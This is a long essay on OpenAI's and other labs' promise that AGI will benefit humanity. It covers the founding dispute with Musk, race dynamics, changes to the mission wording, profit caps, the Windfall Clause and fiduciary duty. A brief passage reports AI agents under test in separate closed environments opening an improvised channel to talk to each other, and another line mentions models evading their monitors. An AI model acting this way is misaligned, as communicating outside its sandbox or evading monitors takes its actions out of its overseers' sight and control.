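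Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares and initial control of the company. He said his control would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, where he expected to have about 25% of the influence. This did not reassure Ilya Sutskever and Brockman, who emailed him that September to say the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk broke off the talks within minutes, and he left the board in February 2018.

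Altman gave a similar account of the quarrel at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they believed no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He had an interest in saying this, because Musk was asking the court to remove him from OpenAI's board. But the 2017 emails support him, and Musk had written in 2016 that the founders created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI.

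Altman's testimony is hard to reconcile with the fourth step of the argument. If good intentions are not enough to trust one person with AGI, it isn't clear why they should be enough for five. The founders needed an institution that could restrain the group after its members disagreed, became rich or changed their minds.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes a less ambitious argument. It calls its position a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This argument requires Anthropic to stay close enough to the leaders to study the most capable models and influence what competitors and governments regard as responsible, but not to build AGI first.

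OpenAI also thinks it needs to be at the frontier. It argues in its Charter that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", and claims in a later essay on its plans for AGI that its best safety work has come from its most capable models. The claim is plausible, since nobody can study how a model evades its monitors until a model can do it. But outside testers such as METR study leading models without building them, and a lab could do useful safety research on models a year behind the best. Building at the frontier gives a lab earlier access and more influence, but also adds a competitor.

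### Does joining the race make it safer?

This is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose that, without a new lab, a careless company will certainly build AGI first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful new lab would run a risk of only 10% if it won. However, its arrival makes the careless company hurry, which raises that company's risk to 25%. If the careful lab's chance of winning is $p$, the overall risk is:

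$$10\% \times p + 25\% \times (1-p)$$

This is below the original 20% only if the careful lab has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. If the race makes the careful lab hurry too, and its risk rises to 15%, it needs a better-than-even chance of winning. The numbers are invented, and a lab that persuaded its competitors to be more careful could help without winning. But the example shows that a lab with good intentions can still make everyone less safe by competing.

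Musk's estimates made the case for joining look weak. In January 2018 he thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that December he put its chance of being relevant at 0%. If he had been right, the lab would mostly have added pressure, but he was badly wrong about its prospects. He also wanted OpenAI to get far more money or merge with Tesla.

OpenAI was set up to counter Google, and it published its research to spread the benefits of AI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale.

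Commenters on the archive more broadly accuse OpenAI of dramatically intensifying a race in which DeepMind had no real competitor. The emails partly support this. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI responded by raising their pay. Musk wanted the organisation to have "a high sense of urgency". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries about a race to the bottom, in which each lab would be better off if all took more care but expects to lose out if it does so alone.

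There would probably have been a race anyway, since Google was already spending heavily and the Chinese government announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. A leader with no competitors might also have been careless, and outsiders would have had nobody to compare it with. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tested each other's models for safety problems, in an exercise Felstead cites. That cooperation is useful, but it didn't require either company to slow down.

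Each new founder could also repeat the argument's five steps with the existing labs as the dangerous builders, and each new lab gives the others another reason to hurry. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and some of their colleagues left to start Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. OpenAI's founders gave other options less attention. One commenter notes that they seem to have done little to explore joining someone else's project to improve it, and in June 2015 Altman wanted to hold back a letter about regulation until their own project was under way.

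OpenAI's founding probably sped up the race to AGI, though nobody can say by how much. Whether it also made AI safer depends largely on what Google would have done without OpenAI, which is very hard to know. The argument for founding OpenAI is therefore a poor basis for confidence.

### Other reasons to make the promise

A promise to benefit humanity can also be useful to the company that makes it.

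The clearest evidence for why labs make this promise concerns recruitment. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In the opening of the announcement, OpenAI hoped that its goal and structure were "what matters most to the best in the field". It needed to offer something other than money. It first offered founding staff $175,000 a year and soon raised this to $275,000, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI lab. On launch day, Altman reported that people felt great because DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". In 2018, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

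Openness was also partly a recruiting tool. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", but that it would be fine not to share the science later. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and Musk replied "Yup". They didn't keep this entirely secret, since Brockman drafted a similar answer for Wired two months later, but anyone who joined in order to publish would have wanted to know that the sharing might stop.

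The need to raise money explains less of the promise. The founders announced $1 billion in commitments because Musk said $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's or Facebook's spending. But as a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). The promise did attract donors, and one reportedly might have given more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. But the large companies that considered investing in 2018 seemed willing to do so "just for access reasons", so a share in the technology mattered more to them than the mission.

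Tax status is an even weaker explanation for the promise. A charity needs a public purpose to keep its tax exemption, so OpenAI had to state one. But it didn't have to become a charity, and Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic make similar promises without being charities.

Legitimacy better explains why the promise has lasted. Brockman thought the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution was to enter the field as a "neutral group" and talk about "humanity winning". Musk saw "a lot of value" in having the public root for OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* described OpenAI's 2026 principles as also serving as a rationale for its business moves.

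The founders may still have been sincere, since their private emails to each other, like their public announcements, expressed worry about who would control AGI. But repeating the promise is weak evidence of commitment, because the promise is so useful that a company would have reason to keep making it even if its leaders had stopped caring about it.

### How OpenAI changed its wording

US charities describe their mission in a tax return each year. The tax authority can use this description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption, so the wording has some legal weight. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2024.

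| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole", without needing a financial return; help the world build safe AI; spread benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible; share plans openly |
| 2018 | Removed the part about working within a larger community and sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Removed "as a whole" after "humanity" |
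| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; undertook to develop and deploy safe AI itself instead of helping the world build it |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The loss of "safely" got the most attention. Fortune (2026) reported that the word had been in every earlier filing, but Willison found that OpenAI added it only in 2022. Earlier versions did mention "safe" AI, so Fortune was right that safety had always been there in some form. OpenAI's Charter has included nearly the same short sentence as the 2024 filing since 2018, but the Charter follows it with a commitment to build "safe and beneficial AGI", which the filing omits.

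The word "safely" has also disappeared from OpenAI's copy of its 2015 announcement, which now calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The phrase ends with "as is possible safely" in the copy that Conn posted on launch day (*OpenAI Announced*, 2015) and in the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Somebody may only have been tidying a clumsy phrase, but the edit removed safety as a stated limit on how widely OpenAI would distribute AI.

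The bigger loss in 2024 was arguably the aim of spreading benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. "All of humanity" specifies who should benefit, but not how much. If AGI made one investor $1 billion richer and everyone else $1 richer, all of humanity would have benefited, but very unevenly.

In its 2023 filing, OpenAI still described itself as "unconstrained" by any need for a financial return, four years after it created a for-profit arm to raise billions of dollars.

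### Four meanings of "benefits all"

The promise could mean that everyone gets access to AGI, that everyone shares the money it makes, that nobody is harmed, or that nobody gains undue power. OpenAI endorses some version of all four in its public policy agenda, which lists "empowerment" for everyone, "universal prosperity", "resilience" against new risks, and "democratization", which means resisting the concentration of power.

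Access is the easiest benefit to deliver and measure, because a company can offer a free version of its product and count the users. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, treated broad access as central to the mission at an event that OpenAI (2026) hosted. But a free assistant doesn't do much for a translator if her clients use the same assistant to replace her. The company can also raise the price or withdraw the product, so people who depend on it don't control whether they keep it.

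Sharing the money would help the translator more. Achiam hopes automation will meet everyone's basic material needs at low or no cost, and personally favours new or larger social safety nets in case the economy changes too fast for people to adapt. OpenAI's principle, "a future where everyone can have an excellent life", doesn't specify an amount, a date or who would pay.

A promise to harm nobody is almost impossible to keep literally, since almost any useful technology puts someone out of work. A looser version requires only that the benefits outweigh the harms overall, but this would let a lab ruin a few people as long as it helped enough others. An intermediate version requires that anyone who loses be compensated. Achiam sees acceptable risk as something society has to negotiate, which is sensible, but the process he described doesn't yet exist on anything like the necessary scale.

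OpenAI promises in its Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but "unduly" is open to wide interpretation. The Decoder points out that Altman's 2026 principles focus on putting AGI in users' hands, and that he doesn't present a range of competing providers as an alternative. Even if millions of people used AGI every day, one company could still decide what the technology does for them.

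A lab can meet some of these standards while failing others. A company could give everyone free access to AGI, pay them all a yearly dividend and never have a serious accident, while its chief executive controlled the only system on which every government and business depended. Nobody should want one person to have that much power. If the company published the model so that anyone could run a copy, it would spread the power more widely, but somebody might use a copy to design a pathogen.

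In OpenAI's *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman acknowledges that there may be periods when the company has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". In its earlier essay on AGI, OpenAI wanted "public consultation for major decisions" and thought people should share widely in both the governance and the benefits of AGI. It did not explain how the public would be consulted or whether OpenAI would have to accept the answer.

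### The promise to stop competing

The Charter's most specific commitment is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI made this commitment because it feared a race late in AGI's development "without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

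This addresses the danger in the founding argument. If two careful labs are racing, one can withdraw and lend its researchers and computers to the other, which gives both less reason to cut corners. OpenAI repeated the idea in its 2019 draft announcement of its for-profit arm, telling investors it was willing to merge with such a lab even if the investors got nothing.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed. The phrase "before we do" is also ambiguous. The promise could apply whenever a suitable rival is within about two years of AGI and OpenAI hasn't built it yet, or only when that rival is also ahead of OpenAI. Under the second reading, OpenAI would never have to step aside while it believed it was in the lead.

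The events of September 2026 show how much this matters. If Brockman was right that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, then Anthropic, which had a comparable model, had also reached AGI or come very close, and Anthropic is about as plausible a "safety-conscious project" as OpenAI is likely to find. On the broad reading, the condition had probably been met some time before. On the narrow reading, it may never have been met, and if OpenAI already had AGI, nobody could build it "before" OpenAI. People who think AGI is still decades away would say the question hasn't come up.

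OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the promise. The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's directors had approached Anthropic about a merger after dismissing Altman. No merger followed, and the directors were dealing with a leadership crisis, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if a rival were about to build AGI.

Keeping the promise would also be difficult legally. Antitrust law exists to prevent agreements in which one company stops competing with another. Felstead reports that people inside labs worry even joint safety work could draw scrutiny from regulators, and Anthropic has asked for guidance on what is allowed. He proposes legally protecting some forms of cooperation, including an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold.

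OpenAI's newer principles are vaguer. Euronews (2026) reports that the company expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve" serious problems "before proceeding further". This covers more kinds of danger than the Charter's promise and could mean a joint pause. But index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* notes that the new text doesn't mention stepping aside. OpenAI still publishes the Charter, so it hasn't formally withdrawn the promise, but its leaders now have a more recent document that doesn't include it.

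### Sharing the money

OpenAI's main financial commitment was a cap on profits. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and expected to set lower limits for later investors. Any returns above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a 50-fold cap.

Under the 100-fold cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion:

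| Return on $10 million without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

The cap made no difference to a merely excellent investment. It was a promise about extraordinary success, which OpenAI thought AGI would bring.

OpenAI also meant the cap to improve safety, by removing the incentive to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose the investor's stake has already reached the $1 billion cap, and a risky product has a 50% chance of raising it to $5 billion and a 50% chance of making it worthless. Without the cap, the gamble is worth $2.5 billion on average, so it looks attractive. With the cap, the investor can't receive more than $1 billion, so the gamble is worth only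 $500 million and the investor should oppose it. But the cap discouraged recklessness only when a stake was close to the limit. It makes no difference to a gamble that could raise a $100 million stake to $1 billion.

OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, and investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit got a stake of about 26% instead of everything above the cap. If the capped claims of all investors and employees had totaled $100 billion, then on total returns of $120 billion the nonprofit would get $20 billion under the cap and about $31 billion from a 26% stake. On returns of $1 trillion, it would get $900 billion under the cap but only $260 billion from the stake. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much worse if AGI is as valuable as OpenAI has said it would be.

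OpenAI's nonprofit had holdings worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is enormous for a charity, but it comes to about $20 per person on Earth. If "benefits all" means sharing the money, the nonprofit would need to become far richer, or OpenAI would have to rely on cheaper goods and services to provide most of the benefit.

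Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in a 2020 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Any AI company, with or without a nonprofit, could sign this binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became huge relative to the world economy. The rates rise in brackets, like an income tax. In the report's example, the company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

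If world output is $100 trillion a year, the brackets work out as follows:

| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | about 10% |
| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | about 34% |

Companies are meant to sign before they know which of them will win. A company with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making $2 trillion in a given year would get the goodwill immediately, at an expected cost of only about $209 million for that year. Signing would cost a company much more once it had won.

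A company that signed could still reduce what it owed by moving profits to a subsidiary outside the agreement, or by spending them on more computers. It could also cut its prices, which would at least benefit its customers. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because a company that makes 2% of the world's output could hire the best lawyers and pressure most governments. Even if it paid in full, it would keep about $1.8 trillion a year and full control of the AGI that earned it.

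## Why might control of AGI belong with people bound to serve humanity?

A company could give away most of its profits from AGI and still decide alone what the technology does and who can use it. OpenAI addresses this in its Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The idea is that if AGI gives a few people great power over everyone else, they should have a legal duty to use it on everyone else's behalf. Their personal goodness would then matter less, because a court could hold them and their successors to that duty.

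### What a fiduciary duty is for

Some kinds of help are hard to buy with an ordinary contract. A patient can't write down what her surgeon should do about every complication, because she doesn't know what the complications are. She has to let the surgeon decide while she is unconscious.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, describe two standard justifications for fiduciary duties, and both apply to the surgeon. The first is that a person who gives an expert power over her body or money is vulnerable and needs more protection than the ordinary good faith of business provides. The second, an economic justification, is that a contract with an expert always has gaps, so the law fills them with the terms the two sides would have chosen if they could have bargained over everything.

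The two main duties are loyalty, which means putting the other person's interests before one's own, and care, which roughly means doing the job competently. Courts apply these duties after the event, so the expert is free to use her judgment but may have to defend it later.

A duty of loyalty can be very strict. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) retells the New York case *Meinhard v. Salmon*, in which two men had leased and developed a property together. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court ruled that Salmon had breached his duty because the opportunity came out of their joint business and he should have let Meinhard share in it.

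A duty of care starts out vague but can become more precise over time. In 1830 a court told trustees to prefer regular income to speculation when investing. Many US states have since replaced this with a rule based on modern portfolio theory, so a judge can compare a trustee's investments with an accepted professional standard. No comparable standard exists for AGI developers, so a court would have little basis for judging whether one had been prudent.

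### Why AGI seems to fit

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, identify three beliefs behind the decision to give power over a company's investors to people bound to serve humanity: that the company should benefit society broadly, that directors chosen by investors can't be trusted to make it do so, and that other people can represent society instead.

The first belief is easy to accept for AGI, because much of the risk would fall on people who never agreed to it. Someone who has never used a chatbot could lose her job to one, or die in an epidemic that somebody designed with its help. She is at least as vulnerable as the surgeon's patient, and she didn't choose the people whose decisions put her at risk.

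The decisions are also hard to write down beforehand. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in separate closed environments began talking to each other on an improvised message board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal experts and former OpenAI staff. The company's founders could hardly have drafted a rule for that in 2015, so somebody had to decide when it happened whether to stop the tests.

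The reason for the second belief is that an investor shares in all of a company's gains but can lose no more than she put in, however much damage the company does. She may therefore favour a gamble that is bad for the world as a whole.

Other industries raise the same concerns. A chemical plant also endangers its neighbours, and governments handle that risk with inspections and liability for damage, without making the plant's directors fiduciaries for the town. The case for fiduciary control of AGI therefore also depends on the claim that outside rules will come too late or be too weak. Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology, and see potential benefits in having someone inside the company to protect the public. The case would be much weaker if regulators could inspect AI models as thoroughly as they inspect aircraft.

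### Does the Charter sentence bind anyone?

OpenAI states in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but this probably doesn't bind the company by itself. Although lawyers often call a company's certificate of incorporation its "charter", OpenAI's Charter is a separate statement of principles. Latsonas doubts that a duty to something as broad as "humanity" can constrain anyone. OpenAI also promises to "minimize" conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. A fiduciary should address such conflicts, but this promise is weaker than the rule for lawyers, who are supposed to avoid them.

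Until October 2025, OpenAI gave the Charter legal weight in another way. Its for-profit arm was a limited liability company with an operating agreement, a contract that set out how it had to be run. The agreement put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the clause in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit's board managed the for-profit, and the attorneys general supervised the nonprofit, so a public official could have acted if the board had put profit first.

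The directors of the PBC that replaced this company normally only have to balance the mission against profit. But under OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general, the PBC must adopt the Charter as its principles, and its directors may consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. The Charter's sentence therefore has the most legal support in decisions such as whether a model is safe to release, and much less in decisions about prices or which countries get access first.

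Musk argued that his early donations had created a charitable trust. The court let that claim proceed in its *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, but the jury later sided with OpenAI.

### Can humanity be a beneficiary?

It isn't obvious how anyone could be loyal to all of humanity, because people want incompatible things from AGI. Automated call centres might give customers in Ohio cheaper service and put workers in Manila out of a job. Developing AGI more slowly and safely might protect people born in 2050 but delay a new drug that patients need in 2027.

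Trust law has a way to deal with conflicts like these. The trustees of a pension fund serve retired members, who may want safe investments, and young members, who may want growth. They owe both groups a duty of impartiality. As Benthall and Shekman explain, this duty requires trustees to keep their own interests and favouritism out of their decisions, but not to treat every beneficiary equally. Applied to AGI, it would stop a director from favouring Ohio because she owns shares in a company there. It wouldn't determine how many jobs in Manila an honest director should trade for cheaper service. Two honest boards could reach opposite decisions and both satisfy the duty, so it is better for catching corruption than for deciding what is good for people.

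#### A duty to a purpose

Charities avoid the problem in part because their directors owe their duties to the charity's purpose, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter on OpenAI and Anthropic. A malaria charity doesn't have to identify every future patient or find out what they all want. A purpose trust is similar. It has no particular beneficiaries who could go to court, so whoever sets it up has to name somebody to enforce its terms, or a court will.

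A duty to humanity can therefore become a duty to pursue a purpose such as "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity". The people bound by it then don't have to obey eight billion people at once, but the duty works best when the purpose is specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. If land is left for a hospital, anyone can see that building a hotel on it is a breach, but a lab's directors could claim to be benefiting humanity whether they released a powerful model or withheld it. A purpose that broad would still rule out some conduct, such as directors secretly enriching themselves. Ruling out much more would require additional, narrower duties, for example a duty to obtain an outside safety test before each release.

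#### States as fiduciaries

The closest existing theory is about governments. Cicero compared governing to trusteeship, and the law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent have developed the comparison into a theory of public and international law. *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (Fox-Decent and Criddle, 2009) argues that a state owes a fiduciary duty to everyone subject to its power, including foreigners, because it has taken on powers that nobody can resist. The state must give them all equal security under the rule of law and protect them from domination. *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2016) adds that a state's actions are legitimate only if they can always be interpreted as taken on behalf of everyone under its power.

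Their 2009 article applies its theory to "statelike actors" as well as states. Today's labs don't have power that people can't escape, but if AGI ever gave a company such power, the theory would offer a reason why the company owed those people a duty even if it had never promised one.

The theory also suggests a more modest duty than the one in the labs' mission statements: a duty not to dominate. People disagree about which benefits they want from AGI, but almost everyone has an interest in not living at the mercy of whoever controls it. This duty is therefore more plausibly owed to humanity than a duty to produce the best possible future.

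Leib and Galoob argued in 2016 that international law is the wrong kind of law for fiduciary duties, because a true fiduciary must care about the beneficiary's interests for their own sake, and international law mostly governs what states do, not why. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that most theories of fiduciary law aren't concerned with private motives, and that what matters in public law is whether officials can justify their decisions publicly. Their version is more practical for an AGI company, because outsiders can read the reasons a board gives for releasing a model but can't see whether a director cares about humanity.

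In *The Worlds of Fiduciary Theory*, Mégret asks what it would take to put the idea into practice "beyond the nice-sounding title". States at least have courts and, in democracies, elections. A company that adopted the same duty would need a substitute.

### Who chooses and removes the fiduciary?

People bound to serve humanity are unlikely to resist investors for long if investors choose them. But if no outsider can remove them, they may do whatever they like. Fried and Reiter call people in that position "agents without principals", because they act for society but society can't instruct or fire them.

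Critics usually expect people bound to serve humanity to do too little, because the company needs money and they have no strong incentive to obstruct it. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission". The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. In July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

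Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling Ben & Jerry's there permanently, so the directors' attempt to end those sales had the opposite effect.

This is a good warning about open-ended missions, but one ice-cream company is weak evidence, and Fried and Reiter's only other case of directors whom investors could not fire is OpenAI. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Foundations control some very successful companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, though Fried and Reiter point out that in those companies the mission and the investors' interests mostly align.

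One way out of the dilemma may be to protect a lab's fiduciaries as judges are protected. In many countries a government can't dismiss a judge because it dislikes a ruling, but judges have to give reasons, a higher court can overturn them, and they can lose their jobs for corruption. Fiduciaries could similarly have fixed terms and be removed only for a breach of duty. But if the founders appointed the first ones, they would probably choose people who agreed with them. Anthropic instead lets a supermajority of stockholders remove its trustees, which reduces the danger that the trustees will overreach but makes them more likely to do too little.

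### What can it do when others can leave?

A board may have all the legal power it needs and still be unable to use it. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter attributes this to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own shares and also provide something the company can't do without. An ordinary shareholder who sells out hardly affects the next model, but the company may be unable to build it if the researchers resign together or a cloud company withdraws its computers. OpenAI's board met this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days.

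One possible remedy is to change what these people gain from risk. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But such awards typically pay out after three years, so a danger that takes ten years to appear wouldn't affect them. Labs could instead raise money through low-interest debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would make abandoning it expensive for the existing owners. However, labs would have difficulty finding enough lenders who would accept a low return.

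Customers can leave too. If one lab holds back a dangerous product, a competitor without such a duty may sell it instead. Fried and Reiter therefore expect little social benefit unless most of the industry adopts similar arrangements. Their view seems right for a product that rivals can match within weeks. A lab with a longer lead can meaningfully delay the product's arrival, and the delay is more useful if others spend it repairing software or writing rules. A duty to humanity doesn't require useless sacrifices, so directors would have to judge whether holding back would help. Under pressure, they might always conclude that somebody else would have released the model anyway.

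### Guardianship or consent?

A patient can refuse surgery and a client can fire her lawyer, but humanity never appointed the people who run AI labs. In this respect they are more like a child's guardians. The law gives guardians power without the child's agreement because a young child can't manage her own affairs. Adults would normally resent being treated this way, even by a guardian who always acted in their interest.

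Suppose the directors of an AGI company are loyal. They take no extra money, listen to experts and choose what they think is best for everyone. People would still depend on the directors' continued goodwill and would have no way to say they wanted something else. This is close to what Criddle and Fox-Decent mean by domination, so loyalty alone would not be enough by their own standard.

Defenders can answer that states also have power over people who never agreed to it. Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, in *Fiduciary Government*, present the fiduciary idea as an alternative to social contract theories, which base a government's authority on some kind of agreement by the people it governs. For example, a country's police owe protection to a foreign visitor even though she has not meaningfully consented to the country's laws.

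Defenders can also say that the duty limits power without creating a right to it. If a company is going to control AGI anyway, people are better off if its directors have legal duties. This is a convincing argument for imposing the duty, but it does not show that control belongs with those directors, because the same duty could apply to a public agency or an elected body. In 2017 Altman said that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole", but accountability requires that humanity, or somebody acting for it, be able to object.

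### A board decides whether to wait

Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has finished Harbor, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its safety team thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals will use Harbor to cause $500 billion of damage. Six more months of work would cut the risk to 1%, but competitors would take many of the lab's customers in that time. If the damage occurs, the lab makes no profit, pays its entire value in compensation and goes bankrupt.

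| | Release now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if nothing goes wrong | $20 billion | $8 billion |
| Chance of disaster | 10% | 1% |
| Average result for investors | $8 billion gain | $6.9 billion gain |
| Average result for investors and victims together | $32 billion loss | $2.9 billion gain |

Investors do slightly better on average if the lab releases Harbor now, because $400 billion of the damage would fall on other people. With those people's losses included, waiting is better by about $35 billion. Early users would benefit from having Harbor sooner, but that benefit would have to be worth $35 billion to make releasing it now the better choice.

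The board of an **ordinary corporation** owes its duties to the company and its shareholders, so the $400 billion doesn't count directly. The board could still wait. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest, and these directors could reasonably say that bankruptcy and lasting damage to the lab's reputation worried them more than the averages suggest. Their legal position would be weaker if they announced that they were giving up shareholders' money purely for humanity's sake. They also can't ignore the risk. Gadinis (2026) explains in slides for a law class that Delaware boards must have systems to monitor "mission-critical" risks, and that failing even to try is a breach of loyalty. If courts start to hold AI companies liable for dangerous designs, product safety becomes one of those risks.

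The directors of a **PBC** have to weigh the possible victims as well as the investors, so they can openly choose to wait even though it costs shareholders about $1 billion on average. They could also consider the victims and release Harbor anyway, and a court would probably defer to them. Latsonas notes that Delaware courts have not yet defined what the balance requires, and Not For Private Gain found no reported case, as of May 2025, in which shareholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's public purpose. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly. In the Harbor example, waiting costs very little compared with the harm it could prevent, but the law still leaves the choice to the board.

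If the lab is a charity whose purpose is to make AI benefit humanity, extra profit isn't in itself a legitimate reason to release Harbor early. The directors might still argue that the money would pay for safety research, or that a less careful competitor would otherwise lead the field. On these figures, they would need to show extra benefits worth about $35 billion to justify an early release. That would be hard to do honestly, but their actual estimates would be much less certain than these, and they could be tempted to adjust them.

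| Legal form | May the board wait? | Must it wait? | Who can challenge a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Yes, if waiting plausibly helps the company | No | Shareholders |
| PBC | Yes, even if waiting costs shareholders money | No | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Charity | Yes | Probably, unless release serves the purpose better | The attorney general or another director |

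The legal form matters less for the duty of care. In all three cases, a board would be in legal trouble if it never asked for the safety team's estimate, but would have much more freedom to decide once it had read the estimate carefully.

OpenAI's current structure mixes these forms, since its PBC directors must treat safety decisions more like a charity's directors would. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee made these requests.

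### What a binding arrangement would need

The Harbor example shows what the people in charge would need for a duty to humanity to make a difference. Not For Private Gain asked for much the same when it urged the attorneys general to ensure that OpenAI's nonprofit board had the necessary independence, resources, information and will.

- **Independence.** The people who decide about Harbor should not own shares that rise if it goes on sale, and nobody who does should be able to dismiss them for waiting. They also shouldn't sit on the board they are supposed to supervise, because they would be reviewing their own decisions.
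- **Information.** They need to see the 10% estimate before the release, and preferably from someone other than the managers who want to sell Harbor. Part-time directors will struggle to question a large technical company without staff of their own. Outsiders need information too. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI’s Social Purpose* (2024) recommends that AI labs disclose as much as public companies do about ownership, executive pay and major contracts. This would help expose conflicts of interest, though it wouldn't reveal a dangerous model.
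- **Power to act.** They must be able to stop the release and replace executives who ignore them. The right to elect directors is not enough, because the directors of a PBC have the same duty to balance profit and purpose whoever elected them. The power also has to survive a threat by employees to resign, and the company shouldn't be able to remove it by amending its own rules.
- **Someone able to enforce the duty.** This person or office needs a legal right to go to court and a reason to use it. An attorney general has the right, but also has many other charities to supervise. Shareholders watch a company closely and may be able to sue, but the *Harvard Law Review* chapter doubts that they would sue trustees for allowing an unsafe and profitable strategy. In the Harbor example, they would be suing to make themselves about $1 billion poorer.

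## Has nonprofit control held at OpenAI?

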